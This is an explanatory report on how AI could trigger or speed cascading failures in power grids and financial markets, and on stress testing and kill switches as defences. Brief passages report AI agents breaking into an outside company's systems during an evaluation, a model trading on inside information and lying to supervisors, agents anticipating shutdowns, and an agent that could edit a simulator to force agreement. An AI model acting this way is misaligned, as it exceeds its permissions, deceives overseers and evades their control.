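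AI has made its most worrying progress in the ability to act, at least when the network can be reached through computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while no other model tested had ever completed it. These practice networks have weaknesses built in, and Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

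Some owners already have the power to act, and AI adds little to it. A government can ban exports, and a large fund can sell whatever it owns. They may lack only better knowledge of the weak point.

Timing an attack well requires current data and patience. BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, says that the attackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine spent more than six months inside the network before a strike that lasted 30 minutes. Software that monitored a grid continuously could wait for an hour when the grid was vulnerable more easily than people could, but it would have to remain undetected the whole time. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real grid, and a failed attempt would warn the operators.

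AI could help someone find a situation in which relays, load shedding or circuit breakers do not work, such as an overvoltage that load shedding makes worse, but it does not weaken these protections. The search would require a model that includes their settings, which in Spain were spread among many companies.

How much operators can help depends on how fast the cascade spreads. They may have minutes to respond when lines overload, but in Spain they had only seconds. An attacker who used AI to act faster, or in several places at once, would leave operators less time. Defenders can also automate their response, but they have to be more careful than attackers because a mistaken disconnection can itself start a cascade.

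Steffenson, who works at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* for a defence that does not depend on winning this race. Operators would identify the functions that must not fail and design their systems so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes. For the four lines, that could mean a device, separate from any computer network, that blocks remote switching while demand is above 330 MW. It would work even against an attacker who knew where the weak point was. It would not stop a storm from bringing down a line, so the operator would still need spare capacity.

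People who know about a weak point usually don't want to exploit it, and this may be the most important barrier. AI agents could remove that barrier without anyone intending harm. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July its agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation, although nobody had told them to attack that company. Owners give an agent that runs a power plant or trades shares the power to act from the start. A trading agent also has current prices and can trade faster than anyone could intervene.

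## Could AI trading agents set off a crash

A trading program with a brokerage account can act on the financial network lawfully, unlike someone attacking a power grid. Such a program might learn that turmoil is profitable and try to cause it. Or many programs might react to the same event in the same way and accidentally cause a crash.

So far, large firms seem to give AI agents little freedom to trade. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). In a survey of British financial firms cited in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025),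 55% of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. High-frequency traders and some hedge funds are experimenting with neural networks that trade with minimal human involvement, but they have too little good data for many markets, and their risk managers may not understand why a network took a position.

Small investors may be adopting AI agents faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood, a US broker for the general public, had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

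Concern has also grown. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a risk. But they pointed to cyberattacks, the financing of AI and a possible fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents.

### An agent that profits from turmoil

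In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The committee added that this behaviour might emerge without the firm's managers intending it or knowing about it.

In the earlier example of four indebted funds, a price fall of 1% set off forced sales that lowered the price by another 2%. A trader who had bet on falling prices would have earned about twice as much from the forced sales as from the original fall. A program that learns by trial and error does not need data about the funds to exploit this. If heavy selling has earned it a high score in similar conditions, it will tend to sell heavily again.

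Some evidence supports parts of this story. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to maximize profits and obey securities law. When the model received inside information, it traded illegally and then lied to its supervisors. Other researchers have found that simple learning algorithms can keep prices artificially high without communicating, and a 2024 study by Yang (not the grid researcher) found that two such algorithms can trigger an attack on a currency. These are small, artificial settings, and none of the experiments shows an agent learning to crash a realistic market.

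An AI trading agent would find it hard to learn how to set off a crash because crises are rare. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that one occurs about every 43 years and notes that there are no data on how large trades affect the supply of buyers and sellers. Practising in a simulator would help only if the simulated funds behaved like real ones under stress. The agent could learn more easily from small disturbances, which are much more common. It would also need enough money to move prices, and a firm that let it manipulate the market would be breaking the law. The committee's warning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet.

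### Stay or run

A crash that nobody wants or profits from is easier to explain. Danielsson and Uthemann model it as a choice each investor faces after a shock, either to stay or to run by selling assets or withdrawing money. Running is the right choice if enough others run.

Suppose staying costs 2 and brings in 5 if the system survives. An investor who stays then gains 3 if the system survives and loses 2 if it collapses, while an investor who runs gets zero either way. The system collapses if the share of investors who run reaches θ, so a higher θ means a stronger system. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each investor has an estimate.

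An investor at the tipping point cannot tell how many others will run, and in the model treats every share from none to all as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying is worth 5θ − 2 on average. This is zero when θ is 0.4. In general, investors run if the system's strength is below

θ* = c/b

where c is the cost of staying and b is the payment if the system survives. A system that could bear the departure of 30% of investors therefore collapses in the example, although it would have survived if everyone had stayed.

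Danielsson and Uthemann then assume that people who try to run succeed only with probability p, because they act slowly and get worse prices, while AI agents always succeed. If AI agents make up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

If p is one half, the threshold in the example is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.3 when half of the investors are AI agents and 0.4 when all of them are. A system with a strength of 0.25 is therefore safe without AI agents but collapses when they are half of the investors. The AI agents make a run more damaging, which gives everyone else more reason to join it.

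Better information leaves the threshold unchanged but makes investors' response closer to all or nothing, with fewer needless sales in a sound system and a more complete run in a weak one. If investors rely heavily on the same data, the model can have two possible outcomes for the same system, as with the two banks that fail only because each expects the other to.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. This is their judgement. Their model can't produce such an estimate because it doesn't include the passage of time and represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. Faster crises would change little for shares, which computers already trade in fractions of a second, but could matter more for bank deposits. Barr warned that AI agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and automatically move their owners' money, leaving the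 bank and its regulators less time to respond.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding experiment with four language models in place of 32 finance professionals from London. Herding in these experiments means doing what others do even when one's own information points the other way.

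The traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees all earlier trades and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In one version of the experiment, where following the crowd is never profitable, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, where following the crowd is sometimes profitable, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models traded the same way regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20%.

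This is less reassuring than it looks, because it resulted partly from a mistake. The models often ignored what earlier trades had revealed. In one case the price had fallen to about 15 after a series of sales, and an agent with a bad signal still bought. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset must be worth 30. It did not consider that the earlier sellers had probably received bad signals too.

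The models also earned less by ignoring the crowd. When the researchers told them when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit in that version of the experiment rose from 3.8 to 15 units of its currency. A firm that tuned its agents for profit could therefore bring back some of the herding that the standard models avoided.

The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual convention by using red for good signals and green for bad ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, so this particular weakness may disappear as models improve.

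Language models can also produce bubbles. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in simulated markets, each with 20 agents using the same model. The asset was always worth 14, and the agents knew the dividends and interest rate needed to calculate this. They still expected recent price rises to continue, and during bubbles some wrote that they planned to ride the rise. Bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged these habits and larger when instructions encouraged them.

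Hansen and Lee's traders acted one at a time at a price set by a formula, while Ouyang and Sui's traded with each other over 20 periods and could profit from a rising price. A model that relies on its own signal in the first setting may still chase prices in the second.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested AI investors on a choice much like the one between staying and running. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them may withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

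2θ(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ now measures the quality of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Everyone should withdraw when θ is below 0.5, and everyone should stay when it is above 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

The researchers compared Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice, with the language model DeepSeek R1. After 500,000 rounds of practice, all 30 Q-learning programs withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. Thirty copies of DeepSeek R1, given identical instructions, made different choices when θ was in the middle range. Some predicted that everyone would see the benefit of staying, while others withdrew as a precaution.

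The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund now paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language models behaved as before, but the learning programs withdrew for almost every value of θ. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and avoids even cold stoves. A program that loses money by staying will stay less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that staying pays on average.

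Programs like these could cause a run on a sound fund. The Financial Policy Committee worries that programs could learn to profit from turmoil, but these programs made themselves poorer, so a learning program will not necessarily find such profits.

When each investor received a slightly different estimate of θ, the language models all reasoned that the others would withdraw below some threshold, and their decisions closely matched the theory. They had disagreed earlier because the instructions gave them no common way to predict one another.

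### How many independent traders there really are

A market with thousands of AI agents may have far fewer independent opinions. Suppose the errors of n agents all have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent agents it would be σ²/n. The n agents are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

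independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 agents count as about three, and so do 1,000, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of almost 0.7.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this correlation by giving seven language models the same 64 market situations. After removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, they found that the remaining parts were more alike for pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Models from the same company were not clearly more alike than models from different companies, so a regulator could not ensure variety by requiring firms to use different suppliers. Averaging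 over these models, however many there were, would still leave about half the variance of a single model, which is what averaging over two independent traders would leave.

Acting alike is useful when the agents are right about an asset's value. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

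The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, falsely claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Between 42% and 68% of orders, depending on the model, moved the price towards the true value, compared with all orders under neutral commentary.

The title's claim that better models can make a system riskier is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The market simulations used only three models, and each traded alongside copies of itself. The simulations show that shared false information does great harm, but not that the harm grows with model ability. The commentary also told the agents to use the lower value, so they were partly following instructions.

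### How many agents it takes

Wang and Saxena estimated how many similar agents could crash a market. They measured how three small language models traded in various situations, then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with up to 800 agents that behaved the same way. Each agent managed 300 shares.

When a false report reached almost all the agents, crashes were rare with 100 agents but happened in every run with 300 or more. The 300 agents held fewer shares than were sold in a gradual sale that made the same market fall only 2.6%. The agents did more damage because they sold all their shares within a few minutes.

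The agents could also make a crash worse when there was no false report. The researchers simulated a large sale that lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in May 2010, and added 400 agents whose model tended to sell after losses:

| Simulated market | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 agents that decide every four minutes | 17.3% |
| 400 agents that decide every minute | 35.9% |
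| 400 agents on different schedules | 13.3% |
| 400 agents based on three different models | 12.8% |
| 400 agents, with the pause US exchanges use | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, with an automatic halt on their orders | 9.2% |

Faster agents made the crash much deeper, which supports Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about speed. Using different models or schedules reduced the agents' effect on the crash but did not remove it. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which did not trade on price movements alone, did not deepen the crash. How the particular model responds therefore matters as much as the number of agents.

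### What the experiments say about real markets

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents imitate each other when each has its own private signal. Ross and colleagues gave many agents the same information, as did Wang and Saxena. Agents that ignore each other can still all sell at once if they read the same report and draw the same conclusion. Regulators often call this herding too.

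In the fund experiment, however, identical models with identical information sometimes disagreed. The right choice there depended on guesses about the other investors, so the information alone did not settle it. A report that a share is worth much less than its price gives every reader the same reason to sell. The danger is therefore probably greatest when agents share information that seems to have an obvious meaning.

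None of the simulations is close to a full market. Each has a single asset or fund, and the other participants follow simple rules or do not trade at all. In Wang and Saxena's market, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is roughly the effect it would have on a thinly traded share. The number of agents needed for a crash rises about in proportion to the depth of the market, so moving the price of a large company's shares would take far more agents, all trading that company's shares.

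The simulations also exaggerate how alike professional traders are. High-frequency firms and hedge funds tend to build their own models, according to the Bank of England, and they have risk limits that the simulated agents lack. Agents that serve the general public are more likely to share models and news sources. But the simulated traders have no debts, so the experiments leave out fire sales, which could greatly deepen a fall that AI agents started. The agent counts are best read as illustrations of a mechanism, not as estimates of when a real market would fail.

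The Financial Policy Committee also thinks AI could make markets steadier. Better risk management could leave fewer indebted firms exposed to a sudden price move, and investment advice tailored to each client could make portfolios less alike. By November 2026 the committee was examining how large numbers of AI agents might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

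### Kill switches

A kill switch stops an AI system from acting. Breeden has asked whether markets need safeguards "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse, but she has not proposed a specific design. The obvious alternative is to have a person approve everything an agent does, which she thinks is unrealistic. Danielsson and Uthemann agree that people cannot supervise trading at machine speed, and add that competition rewards firms that remove human supervision.

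Danielsson doubts that a kill switch would work well. Firms may come to depend on AI so much that turning it off does more damage than leaving it on. A crisis may also involve many AI systems at different institutions, and some of these systems might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it, for example by selling early, as human investors may do before a circuit breaker halts trading.

These objections are strongest against switching off every AI system at once. If the systems that normally buy shares stopped along with those selling, the market could run out of buyers, as it nearly did in 2010. The objections are weaker against a narrow control that freezes one agent's new orders. EU rules already require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders, as Wang and Saxena point out, and US brokers must block orders above preset limits.

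Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI traders and found that none described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model. The most widely used design took more than four minutes to reach a decision. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

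In their simulation, an automatic halt after a sharp price fall kept the agents from deepening the crash. But it also stopped 400 agents between 0.6 and 2.4 times in a calm hour if their model traded on price movements. Firms might be tempted to loosen a control that interrupted them so often, although a less sensitive setting still worked well in the simulation.

How the switch handles an agent's existing shares matters even more. When the researchers replaced a limit that stopped losing agents from trading with one that sold their shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, which triggered more sales.

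## How regulators look for weak points, and how fast

Regulators already look for weak points in finance and power grids, but they mostly test scenarios that people have chosen and rarely search for the worst case. They have hardly any map of supply chains to search.

### Testing banks one at a time

In a bank stress test, the regulator describes an imaginary recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Each bank calculates how much it would lose, and the regulator checks whether its remaining capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) would be enough. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) gives each bank's results from that year's test. In 2024, the Bank made its own estimates instead of asking banks for projections, according to its *Stress testing UK banking system* (2024). The Bank now plans a full test every two years, while the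 US Federal Reserve tests the largest American banks every year.

Such a test works well for checking whether a bank could survive a familiar kind of recession, but it can miss how banks affect each other. In the earlier example of four indebted funds, a supervisor who tested each fund separately would have passed them all.

Since 2010, British regulators have also required banks to run reverse stress tests, in which they start from a collapse and work out which shocks could cause it. Suppose a bank can afford to lose £40 million. It loses £1 million for every 1% fall in house prices and £5 million for every percentage point that unemployment rises. In an ordinary test with a 20% fall in house prices and a 3-point rise in unemployment, it loses £35 million and passes. In a reverse test, the bank looks for combinations that would lose it the full £40 million, such as a 20% fall with a 4-point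 rise, or a 10% fall with a 6-point rise. It then judges how likely these combinations are.

This is closer to a worst-case search, because nobody has to guess the right scenario in advance. But each bank looks only for what would ruin that bank, so it could easily overlook a shock that hurts every bank a little and makes them all sell the same bonds.

### Testing the whole financial system

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario, the world's first exercise of its kind, to study such reactions. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, which together accounted for over 60% of trading in British government bonds (gilts). The final report (Bank of England, 2024) describes an imaginary political crisis lasting ten working days, in which gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points and a hedge fund defaults. The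 participating firms received daily figures for about 40 prices and other market measures.

The first round began in November 2023, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. Firms calculated their losses and explained what they would sell, buy or borrow. The Bank added up the answers and looked for plans that contradicted each other. For example, many funds expected to borrow more through repo (short-term borrowing against bonds), but the banks did not intend to lend them more.

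For the second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' own reactions. Corporate bonds lost more value and repo became harder to get. The Bank also told firms where they had misjudged each other, then asked them again what they would do.

Funds, insurers and pension schemes faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral after a loss. The gilt market coped, partly because pension schemes' LDI funds held much larger reserves than in 2022. The corporate bond market did not cope, because firms wanted to sell far faster than anyone would buy. Some sellers were pension schemes raising cash so that their LDI funds could rebuild reserves above the level regulators expect. The reform that made the gilt market safer therefore moved some of the pressure to corporate bonds.

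No single firm could have found this weakness from its own accounts, so the exercise is good evidence that regulators can find weaknesses that participants cannot. But the Bank tested only one scenario, based on past shocks, models and judgement, and a different one might have exposed a worse problem. Two rounds may also be too few to follow a fire sale to its end. And firms reported what they expected to do, but they might act differently in a panic.

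The results also became dated quickly because they were based on firms' positions on 31 October 2023, 13 months before the final report. During 2024, hedge funds went from being net lenders in the gilt repo market to large net borrowers, which would have changed how the same shock affected them.

A second exercise, which began in December 2025, covers private markets, where investors buy companies or lend to them without using a stock exchange or public bond market. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says 46 institutions are taking part, and the 17 asset managers among them have supplied data on more than 520 British companies. As Lyon reported in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (2026), the scenario combines a breakdown in trade with soaring inflation and a steep fall in British output. It runs until 2030 because trouble in private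 lending develops over years. The Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

### Cyber-attacks and outages

Financial regulators come closest to searching like an attacker when they test computer security. In a British scheme called CBEST, hired specialists attack a bank's live systems with its consent, using the methods of real criminals and hostile states. They look for any way in instead of following a fixed scenario. But they test one firm at a time and must avoid doing damage, so they cannot find out how a failure would spread.

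The Bank also runs cyber stress tests, in which firms work out how they would keep services going or restore them after an imaginary attack. The next one, in 2027, will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once.

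AI could leave much less time to respond. The Bank of England cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 solved a difficult software analysis problem in under 11 minutes that took a human expert about 12 hours. The Bank concludes that future tests should probably focus more on attacks that hit several firms at once or spread through a shared supplier.

### Power grids and supply chains

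The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes planning standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and a grid company that breaks them can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation. The standards were voluntary until Congress changed the law after the 2003 blackout.

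Under these standards, planners must assess every year how the grid would perform over the next decade. They simulate the loss of single components and of some combinations, such as two lines on the same towers, and must fix any problems they find. They must also study some extreme events, such as the loss of every line in one corridor. But planners choose which extreme events to study, so a dangerous combination that nobody thought of can go untested. If an extreme event they study causes a cascade, they must consider remedies but don't have to adopt them.

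In the European Union, the N-1 rule is a legal duty that national regulators enforce. The Iberian blackout revealed a gap in the enforcement of a different requirement, since Spanish power plants that failed to control voltage paid no penalty.

Supply chains have no equivalent of the N-1 rule, and nobody has a complete map of them. Even Hungary's tax records leave out imports. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce reported that about half the companies it surveyed about older types of chip did not know where their chips came from. A government could demand better records from firms on its own territory, but the weak point may be a factory in another country.

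### The speed of cascades, tests and inquiries

Grid operators typically repeat the N-1 check every 5 or 10 minutes and their planning studies every year. Financial regulators work more slowly. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, and its full bank stress tests are two years apart. Explaining a collapse and changing the rules can take longer still:

| Event | Time to spread | Routine test beforehand | Official explanation | Main rule change |
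|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 8 minutes | N-1 check, which FirstEnergy did not run | Almost 8 months | Almost 4 years |
| US flash crash, 2010 | About 13 minutes | None | Almost 5 months | 5 weeks for pauses in single shares, almost 3 years for price bands |
| British gilt crisis, 2022 | 5 days | None, only a review in 2018 | 12 days | 6 months |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 22 seconds | N-1 check, which the grid passed | Almost 11 months | 6 weeks |

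The 2003 time in the second column runs from the start of the fast phase to the completion of the blackout. The 2010 time runs from the start of the large sale to the lowest futures price, and the 2022 time from the tax announcement to the Bank's offer to buy gilts. The 2025 time runs from the first large disconnection to the moment Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

Officials had time to meet and decide what to do only in the gilt crisis. In Spain, even a check every five minutes would have been far too slow once the large disconnections began. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, that AI will make this lack of time worse in finance. Supervisors rely on periodic reports and inspections, and help for a market in trouble often has to wait for a committee to decide.

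The weaknesses existed long before the collapses. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had examined pension funds' borrowing four years before the gilt crisis. Spain's grid operator knew before the blackout that renewable plants did little to control voltage. It had already asked for new rules, so the regulator was able to approve them six weeks after the blackout. In both cases, officials knew about at least part of the problem and did not act in time. A faster search would not have helped much unless its results had also convinced them that the danger was urgent.

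Speed matters more when the weakness is new, because an annual study cannot keep up with rapid changes. Hedge funds changed their positions during a single exercise, and Spanish operators reduced their grid's safety margin by switching lines in the half hour before the blackout.

Supply shortages leave officials the most time to respond. In the Nexperia dispute, more than three weeks passed between China's export ban and Honda's shutdown in Mexico. With a good map of the supply chain, officials could have used those weeks to find out which factories would run short first.

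### A regulator, a firm and an attacker

A regulator, a large private firm and an outside attacker could all use the search methods described earlier, but they would start from very different positions:

| | Regulator | Large private firm | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confidential data from many firms, with gaps | Full data on itself, little on others | Public or stolen data |
| Computing power | Limited by public budgets | Often the most | Modest for criminals, large for some states |
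| Skill | Knows the network, but competes for AI experts | Can pay for the best experts | Varies widely |
| Legal authority | Can demand data and change the rules | Can change only its own business | None |
| Aim | Keep the whole network safe | Protect itself or make a profit | Cause one serious failure |

The Bank of England has an advantage over private firms because it can combine records of individual derivatives trades and repo loans from many firms, which no bank could obtain about its rivals. But it acknowledges that it has a limited view of who ultimately owns gilts, incomplete data on foreign funds and only partial information about the risks hedge funds take. A large firm knows its own positions better than any regulator does, but it knows much less about everyone else, as firms in the first system-wide exercise found when they misjudged how much the banks would lend.

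Danielsson and Uthemann expect authorities to fall behind in computing power and skill. They put the cost of a high-quality private AI system at hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and doubt most authorities could afford one. Using a commercial system instead could expose confidential data, especially if the supplier is foreign.

This is a serious obstacle for a regulator that wants its own advanced AI model, but less so for one that only wants to search a network for weak points. Some of the searches described earlier took less than half a minute on test networks. A regulator with good data could run many such searches, although more realistic models would take longer.

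Attackers may soon have similar AI tools. AI companies restrict access to their most capable models or add safeguards, which gives defenders a head start. But the Bank of England cites evidence that models anyone can download are only four to eight months behind the most capable ones, and that users can often easily remove the safeguards from these downloadable models. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took more than twice as long as that lag.

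### The defender's dilemma

Attackers' most important advantage is that they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to watch everywhere. Danielsson calls this the defender's dilemma, and he expects AI to increase the advantage as systems become more complex. He also warns about weaknesses that lie between the areas different regulators supervise.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weak points and the defender finds and repairs 99% of them, leaving ten. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the ten, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An attacker who needs only one will probably succeed.

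But finding one weak point is often not enough, because the attacker also needs a way to trigger it at the right time. This calculation also leaves out two advantages that regulators have. They can demand confidential data, while an attacker usually has to search a much rougher model of the network. They can also change the network, which may remove many weak points at once without anyone having to find them.

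After 2022, for example, regulators made all LDI funds hold enough reserves to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. They did not try to predict which fund would fail first or what would set off the next crisis. In the system-wide exercise, the funds coped with a rise of 1.15 points.

That reform also illustrates Danielsson's point about gaps between regulators. The Bank's committee could only recommend the larger reserves. Putting them into effect required guidance from the British pensions regulator and new requirements in Ireland and Luxembourg.

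General safety margins are therefore a convincing answer to the defender's dilemma when officials know what kind of stress to prepare for, but they help less against an unfamiliar kind of failure. More spare capacity on Spain's power lines would not have prevented a cascade of rising voltages, and might have made one more likely, because lightly loaded lines raise voltage.

### The British dispute over AI stress tests

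In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticized the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks that automated systems set off.

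Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the committee's description and listed the Bank's surveys, industry meetings and guidance on AI. She wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority also rejected the criticism, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

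The two sides were closer on stress tests than they seemed. Breeden agreed that the tests were valuable and described three projects. Bank staff were studying how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and were adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. They were also working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might all act alike.

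The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting, but none of these projects had firms work out how they would cope with a market crash caused by AI, which is the committee's main concern. Simulated traders can help explain how such a crash might happen, but a bank cannot learn from them whether it has enough cash to survive one. The 2027 cyber test will involve firms directly, but it covers attacks and outages, not trading.

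The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators oversee those companies' services to the sector. The Treasury said it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

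In October, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026), republished from Bloomberg, reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. Its sources were unnamed, and one said the Bank had not decided anything. The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but its main subject is private markets. If an exercise on AI started as soon as the current one ended and took as long as the first, its final report would appear in the second half of 2028.

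## AI-assisted stress testing as a defence

Regulators and network owners could combine the search methods described earlier into a test repeated as the network changes. They would gather data, build a simulation, search it for damaging shocks, check the worst ones in a more detailed model, ask experts which are plausible, repair the network and test it again. No published project seems to have carried out every step on a real network, but several have tried some of them.

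### One test from start to finish

The four solar plants from the section on the Iberian blackout can serve as an example. Each lowers the voltage by 3 kV, and together they keep it at 432 kV. Three of their relays act at 436, 438 and 440 kV. The fourth should also act at 440 kV but was set to 434 kV by mistake.

Testers first have to collect the settings. A language model could read thousands of maintenance reports and flag any relay that breaks the rules. But the model could misread a number, or a report could be wrong, and a simulation that used 440 instead of 434 would show a safe grid, so engineers still have to inspect some of the equipment. If 10 of 1,000 relays have wrong settings, checking 200 at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to cast doubt on the records.

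The next step is to build a simulation, which engineers call a digital twin if it is detailed and kept up to date with data from the real system. AI can write much of the code, and the testers can check the simulation by replaying past disturbances. A simulation that matches the real system only on calm days may be badly wrong under stress, so the voltage swings in Spain on 22 and 24 April 2025 would have been good test cases.

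The search then removes one plant at a time and follows the relays. In three of the four cases, all the plants disconnect. Surrogate models and learned search programs help most on a real grid, which has far too many combinations to try.

A slower, more detailed simulator has to confirm the worst cases, because some may result from errors in the fast model. An AI agent could prepare these runs and investigate any disagreement between the two. It should not be allowed to edit the detailed simulator, because copying the fast model's error into it would be the easiest way to make the results agree.

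Once experts agree that the failure could happen, the owner corrects the relay, and the testers start again. No single failure now spreads. But if two plants fail at once, the voltage rises to 438 kV, and in five of the six possible pairs the other two plants still disconnect. The owner could fix this with a shunt reactor that lowers the voltage by another 3 kV. The reactor can fail too, so the next round of tests has to include it.

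### Choosing plausible shocks

A search for the worst shock tends to produce absurd ones, such as every market falling by half on the same day. Experts can reject these, but they may also reject a real danger because they have never seen it.

Probability theory can help stress testers judge which causes of failure are most likely. Suppose a bank fails if the falls in two independent markets add up to 6, measured in standard deviations. A fall of 3 in each market would ruin it, and so would a fall of 6 in one and none in the other. If market falls follow a bell curve, the likelihood of falls x and y is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), so the two smaller falls are about 8,000 times as likely as the single large one. If very large falls are more common than a bell curve implies, the single large fall may be the more likely cause.

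Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, proves a general version of this. For a broad class of risks, the larger the loss, the more closely its causes cluster around the most likely combinations. Deo therefore calls a shock plausible if it lies near one of them. To generate such shocks, the method takes ordinary observations and multiplies each component z_j by s^κ_j, where s is a number above 1 and

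κ_j = log(1 + z_j) / log(1 + z_max)

Here z_max is the largest component. With s = 4, losses of 99 and 9 become 396 and 18, so the largest loss quadruples while the smaller one doubles. This stretches the data without changing which risks tend to be extreme together.

Deo tested the method on model networks of reinsurers and of banks that owe each other money. The method reproduced the pattern of severe losses even where the comparison methods generated no severe scenarios. This would help with the plausibility step, but the shocks are still scaled-up versions of those in the data. If two markets have never moved together, the data provide no basis for predicting that they will, so experts still have to look for new connections.

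*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a related method of reverse stress testing that searches simulations for the most plausible causes.

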